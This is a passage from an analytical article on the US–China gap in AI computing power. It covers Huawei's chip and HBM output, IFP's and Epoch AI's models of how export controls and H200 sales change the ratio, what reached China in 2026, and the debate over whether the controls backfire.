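Software widens the gap. DeepSeek found that Huawei's Ascend 910C reached 60% of an H100's performance in practice, compared with 76% on paper. DeepSeek also tried to train a model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help.

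Huawei looks stronger on memory bandwidth, but its entire 2026 output is still only between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's by that measure. At the $20,000 price Epoch AI assumed for the 950DT, the chip would offer the same bandwidth per dollar as a $40,000 B300. But Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) put the 950DT's price at more than $37,000 in September, which cuts its bandwidth per dollar to about half of the B300's. A low price would not have increased Huawei's supply.

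Faster growth in Chinese HBM is the most plausible way for Huawei to catch up. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over Huawei's domestic supply will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold over the same period. Multiplying the two gives a gap in computing power of almost 200-fold in 2026 and about 100-fold in 2028. These ratios are much larger than the current 26 to one because they exclude smuggled, stockpiled and slower memory.

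Even that projection may be optimistic. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei's 2026 share would be 3.3% instead of 3.8% without the 240,000 chips that Epoch AI expected to use Chinese HBM. Huawei has brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months but admits that supply cannot keep up, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. The Information reported that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship will run largely on Korean memory and has asked some to find the memory themselves, according to Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*. US rules bar the Korean companies from selling that memory to China.

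Large-scale smuggling would help Huawei more than these domestic gains, but Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, its output would be only 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and several times that at a Shenzhen broker's recent price of $4,000 per HBM unit.

### From companies to countries

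Comparing Huawei with Nvidia does not give the ratio between China and the United States, because Nvidia sells to customers around the world, Google and Amazon also design AI chips, and Huawei is only one of China's chip designers. According to IDC, the other Chinese designers shipped about half of the 1.65 million Chinese AI chips sold in 2025, led by Alibaba's T-Head with 265,000. In the ChinaTalk interview, host Jordan Schneider rounded these other designers down to zero.

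IFP's estimates provide a way to convert one ratio into the other. For 2026, it forecast 4.34 million B300-equivalents for Nvidia and an average of 111,000 for Huawei, a ratio of 39 to one. Three adjustments turn this into a ratio between countries:

- Dividing Nvidia's output by 0.63 adds the other American designers and raises the ratio to 62.
- Multiplying by 0.75, the share of American chips that IFP assigns to US buyers, lowers it to 47.
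- Dividing by 1.5 adds the other Chinese designers, which together produced half as much computing power as Huawei in 2025 according to the research firm Bernstein. This gives IFP's 31 to one.

The adjustments largely cancel out, so the ratio between the countries is about 80% of the ratio between the companies. Applying them to Epoch AI's newer estimates lowers the ratio from 26:1 to 21:1. IFP's figure of 31:1 is higher partly because it measures chips in TPP instead of H100e, and TPP rates Blackwell chips higher because they support FP4.

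The multiplier for other Chinese designers is especially uncertain. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecast that Chinese companies would ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026. If Huawei makes 1.5 million of them, the others make about 40% as many as Huawei. In IDC's broader count for 2025, the others shipped slightly more chips than Huawei, though many of those chips are weaker. If the other designers matched Huawei in computing power, the ratio between the countries would fall from 21 to about 16. These ratios count only Chinese-designed chips for China, so any American chips that reach Chinese buyers would lower them further.

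## Working out what export controls do to the ratio

The estimated US leads of 31 to one and 21 to one assume that China gets no American chips. In October 2025, IFP calculated how far the lead would shrink if China could buy or smuggle them. The US government was then considering whether to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a Blackwell chip expected to have half the B300's speed at about half the price. IFP estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s, so the weaker chip would hardly hold back a buyer with enough money.

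### IFP's model

The model has three fixed inputs, all for 2026 and in B300-equivalents:

- American designers produce 6.89 million, of which Nvidia produces 4.34 million.
- Chinese designers produce 167,000.
- US buyers get 75% of the American chips that do not go to China, and buyers in other countries get the rest.

The result then depends on how many American chips China gets and on supply elasticity, meaning whether chipmakers can make extra chips for China or must take them from other customers. If supply is elastic, American buyers get as many chips as they would have without the exports. In millions of B300-equivalents:

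US lead = (0.75 × 6.89) ÷ (0.167 + American chips in China)

If supply is inelastic, China's chips come out of the same 6.89 million:

US lead = 0.75 × (6.89 − American chips in China) ÷ (0.167 + American chips in China)

If China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output, or 1.13 million, its total is 1.30 million. With elastic supply, the United States still gets 5.17 million and leads by 4.0 to one. With inelastic supply, the United States gets 4.32 million and leads by 3.3 to one.

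| American chips that go to China | Millions of B300-equivalents | US lead, elastic supply | US lead, inelastic supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| 4% of all output, smuggled | 0.28 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.13 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.95 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 45% of all planned output | 3.10 | 1.6 | 0.9 (China leads by 1.1) |

The 26% was China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The 45% is based on the assumption that China would stockpile chips as it did chipmaking equipment in 2024, when several foreign suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue there. IFP called the inelastic case in the last row extreme because it would require Google and Amazon, which mostly rent out their chips, to sell them to China or build large data centres there.

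IFP's text gives 31% instead of 45% for the elastic case in the last row. The 31% is China's share of the larger total after chipmakers expand production, 3.10 ÷ (6.89 + 3.10). If China received 31% of planned output, the US lead would be 2.2, not 1.6.

### Which inputs matter most

The number of American chips that reach China has the largest effect on the ratio. If 2.4% of American output reached China, it would equal everything IFP expected Chinese companies to make and would cut the ratio from 31 to about 15. China's own production matters much less once it can import chips. Doubling that production would halve the ratio if there were no exports, but would lower it only from 2.4 to 2.3 if China bought 45% of Nvidia's chips.

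Supply elasticity affects the ratio much only if China gets many chips. Limited factory capacity is only one reason supply might be inelastic. IFP notes that Chinese customers who rent from American cloud companies might switch to their own chips, and the cloud companies would then need fewer.

The smuggling figure is the weakest input. CNAS's estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024 came to about 4% of that year's American output, and IFP assumed the same percentage for 2026. Because IFP expected output to grow sevenfold by then, smuggling would also have to grow sevenfold, to 276,000 B300-equivalents in a single year. If they were all B300s, they would add about 700,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. If smugglers moved only as much computing power as in 2024, the US lead would be 25-fold instead of about 12-fold. The 31-fold lead requires enforcement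 to stop smuggling completely, which IFP said the proposed Chip Security Act might achieve.

These ratios compare only the computing power added in one year, so they overstate how quickly exports would change each country's total. At the end of 2025, the American hyperscalers had about eight times as much computing power as China, counting smuggled chips. Without exports, adding IFP's figures for 2026 output, measured at 8-bit speed, would raise that ratio to about 11. If China bought 26% of Nvidia's chips, the ratio of totals would instead fall to about five, while the ratio of additions would fall from 31 to four.

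### Selling H200s instead

President Trump decided against selling Blackwells, but on 8 December 2025 his administration announced it would allow sales of the H200. This older Hopper chip calculates as fast as the H100 and has about 1.4 times its memory bandwidth. IFP, which had just adapted its model to H200 exports, estimated that an H200 training cluster would cost about 50% more than an equally powerful B300 cluster, so the same money would buy China only 70% as much computing power. IFP also assumed that China would keep smuggling Blackwells, which China would have had no reason to do if it could buy B30As legally.

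The US lead without exports is also different here, at 21 to one in FP8 or 49 to one in FP4 instead of 31 to one, because IFP measured chips in those formats instead of by TPP. A B300 counts for a third less at FP8 than by TPP, so China's chips equal about 250,000 B300s instead of 167,000. Dividing the US total of 5.17 million B300-equivalents by 250,000 gives a lead of about 21 to one.

For the upper figure, IFP tripled about 70% of American output because FP4 is three times as fast. That 70% is Nvidia's 63% plus half of Google's 13%. Google's chips can calculate with 4-bit integers, which help with inference but not training. The adjustment multiplies total American output by 2.4 and raises the ratio to 49.

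With unrestricted H200 sales, the US lead would be at most 4.0 to 1 at FP8 and 6.7 to 1 at FP4. The October formula gives nearly the same figures. If China spends enough to buy 26% of Nvidia's planned output, it gets H200s equivalent to 0.79 million B300s. Adding 0.28 million from smuggled Blackwells and 0.25 million from Chinese chips brings its total to 1.32 million, for a US lead of 3.9 to 1. At FP4, the smuggled Blackwells count three times as much and the American total 2.4 times as much, so the lead is 6.6 to 1. At the low end, the summary of IFP's report gives a lead of 1.2 to 1, while the body gives 1.3 to 1 at FP8 and 2.1 to 1 at FP4.

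FP4 matters more for the H200 than it did for the B30A, which would have given Chinese companies the same format as their American competitors. The H200 doesn't support FP4, so it falls further behind as more developers learn to use the format. But if supply is inelastic, H200 sales could also reduce other buyers' computing power more than B30A sales would have, because a wafer made into Hoppers provides less computing power than one made into Blackwells.

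In his CFR analysis, McGuire considered the sale of three million H200s to China in 2026, about 9% of the computing power he expected Nvidia to produce. He concluded that these chips would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. His high case for Huawei supports this, since three million H200s have about 1.5 times the computing power of the four million Ascend 950s he assumed for 2027. They also have 3.4 times the computing power that Epoch AI now expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

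Split equally, the three million chips would give Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance 750,000 each. McGuire calculated that a data centre with 750,000 H200s would be about three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus, then the largest in operation. Those 750,000 chips would increase China's total computing power by about two-thirds if it started at the 1.1 million H100e in the ownership data, or by about a quarter if it started at ChinaTalk's 2.8 million. They would triple the total only if it started at 375,000 H100e, which is less than Huawei's output in 2025 alone.

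### What reached China in 2026

In January 2026 the US began to review H200 export applications individually, subject to security conditions, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains. By May, US officials had approved sales to ten Chinese companies. But in July a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

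By then the Chinese government was limiting the trade more than the US government was. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 H200s each, although the US had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each. Chinese officials wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland, to protect domestic chipmakers. In November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), citing two unnamed people, reported that about 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and small quantities had entered the mainland by indirect routes.

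On 17 November, Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October and had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. At the $40,000 to $55,000 per H200 that IFP cites, $2.4 billion would buy 44,000 to 60,000 chips. That fits the reported deliveries to internet companies but not a stockpile of 600,000, which would have cost at least $24 billion at those prices. Either Nvidia has not recorded most of the stockpile as sales to China, or the reported number is too high.

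Epoch AI's figures for 2026, converted from company to country totals using the earlier adjustments, give estimated additions of 27.4 million H100e for the United States and 1.32 million for China, before imports and smuggling. One H200 counts as one H100e.

| H200s added to China's total | China's additions, H100e | US lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 million | 21 |
| 60,000, the most that $2.4 billion would buy | 1.38 million | 20 |
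| 600,000, the reported Hong Kong stockpile | 1.92 million | 14 |
| 1 million, if all ten approved companies bought 100,000 | 2.32 million | 12 |
| 3 million, McGuire's projection | 4.32 million | 6 |

A year after the approval, Nvidia's reported sales have therefore barely changed the ratio. The Hong Kong chips could still change it. A count by ownership should already include chips that Chinese companies have paid for, but a count by use should leave them out until they are running.

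The RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful graphics card that complies with the export rules, may matter more than the H200s delivered so far. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of the cards, according to AsiaOne's report on the stockpile. If each has a TPP of 1,600, the limit that IFP applied to the B30A, three million amount to about 300,000 H100e. The limit is higher for chips that pack less computing power into a given area, so the true figure could be larger. Delivering all the cards in one year would lower a 20-fold lead to about 16-fold.

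A further US rule took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule affects the ratio only when computing power is counted by who uses it, not by who owns it or where it is located. If Chinese companies had lost all of the roughly one million H100e that ChinaTalk thinks they rent abroad, the hyperscalers' lead at the end of 2025 would have been eight to one instead of five to one.

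### Do the controls backfire?

Opponents of the controls argue that they will eventually strengthen Chinese chipmakers. Customers that Nvidia cannot serve may buy from Huawei instead, and the revenue helps Huawei develop better chips. Chinese AI developers also have to write software for Huawei's chips, and that software makes the chips more useful to everyone else. Once the chips are good enough, Huawei can compete with American companies in other countries. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, said in an interview that year that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

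IFP and McGuire reply that Huawei already has more customers than it can supply. IFP estimated that in 2025 the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for making advanced logic dies, after adjusting for quality. Accounting for the larger share of Chinese dies that are defective raised the estimate to 170 to 180 times. High-bandwidth memory is also scarce. More orders do not fix either shortage as long as foreign suppliers cannot legally sell China the best chipmaking equipment. On this view, an H200 sold to China adds to its computing power without replacing a Huawei chip.

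Prices support this reply, at least for now. Chinese chipmakers have been raising their prices, and by the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than six million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. If weak demand were holding back Chinese production, buyers would not be paying so much. Huawei made more chips in 2026 than IFP expected, but it relied largely on stockpiled and slower memory, so the higher output does not show that scarcity has enabled China to produce the advanced parts it lacks.

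IFP and McGuire predicted China's response less accurately. McGuire called the refusal to import H20s "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", and IFP expected such restrictions to be short-lived. But Chinese officials also restricted the much better H200, even though companies were eager to buy it. The restrictions weaken the case for exports too, because a government that keeps foreign chips out to protect its own industry will not let Nvidia take Huawei's market.

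IFP concedes that a complete ban could lead the Chinese government to send more Huawei chips to DeepSeek, whose engineers would improve their software faster than less expert users would. But it argues that DeepSeek already works with Huawei under government pressure, and that better software is of little use without enough chips to run it on.

The controls' cost to American companies also depends on supply elasticity. China provided 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, China's licensed purchases of Hopper chips were about 2% of the $107.6 billion Nvidia earned from data centres. If supply is inelastic, Nvidia can use the same production capacity to supply other customers and loses little. If supply is elastic, Nvidia loses the Chinese sales, but exporting the chips would not have left fewer for American buyers. The commercial case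 for exports is therefore strongest when supply is elastic, although exports still increase China's total computing power. McGuire adds that the sales could create competitors for American cloud companies, because Chinese cloud companies have lacked the chips to build large data centres abroad.

Current prices don't show whether scarcity will help China develop its own chipmaking equipment in the longer term. A good test is whether China can build lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Chinese companies were reportedly testing a prototype of a deep-ultraviolet immersion machine, the type needed for advanced AI chips, but IFP doubted that a commercial version would come soon. The Dutch company ASML sold its first such machine in 2003, but chipmakers did not use the technology for chips as advanced as Huawei's until 2018.

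If China produces commercial machines and large volumes of memory within a few years, that would suggest it can overcome the limits IFP and McGuire rely on. To show that the controls caused this, researchers would also need evidence that companies invested more because they could not buy American chips, because China was already pursuing self-sufficiency and kept doing so after the US approved the H200. A large, sustained flow of H200s into the mainland would be a better test. If Huawei's sales and investment then fell, demand would matter more than IFP thinks. If Huawei still sold every chip it could make and kept expanding, the imports would simply have added to China's computing power.
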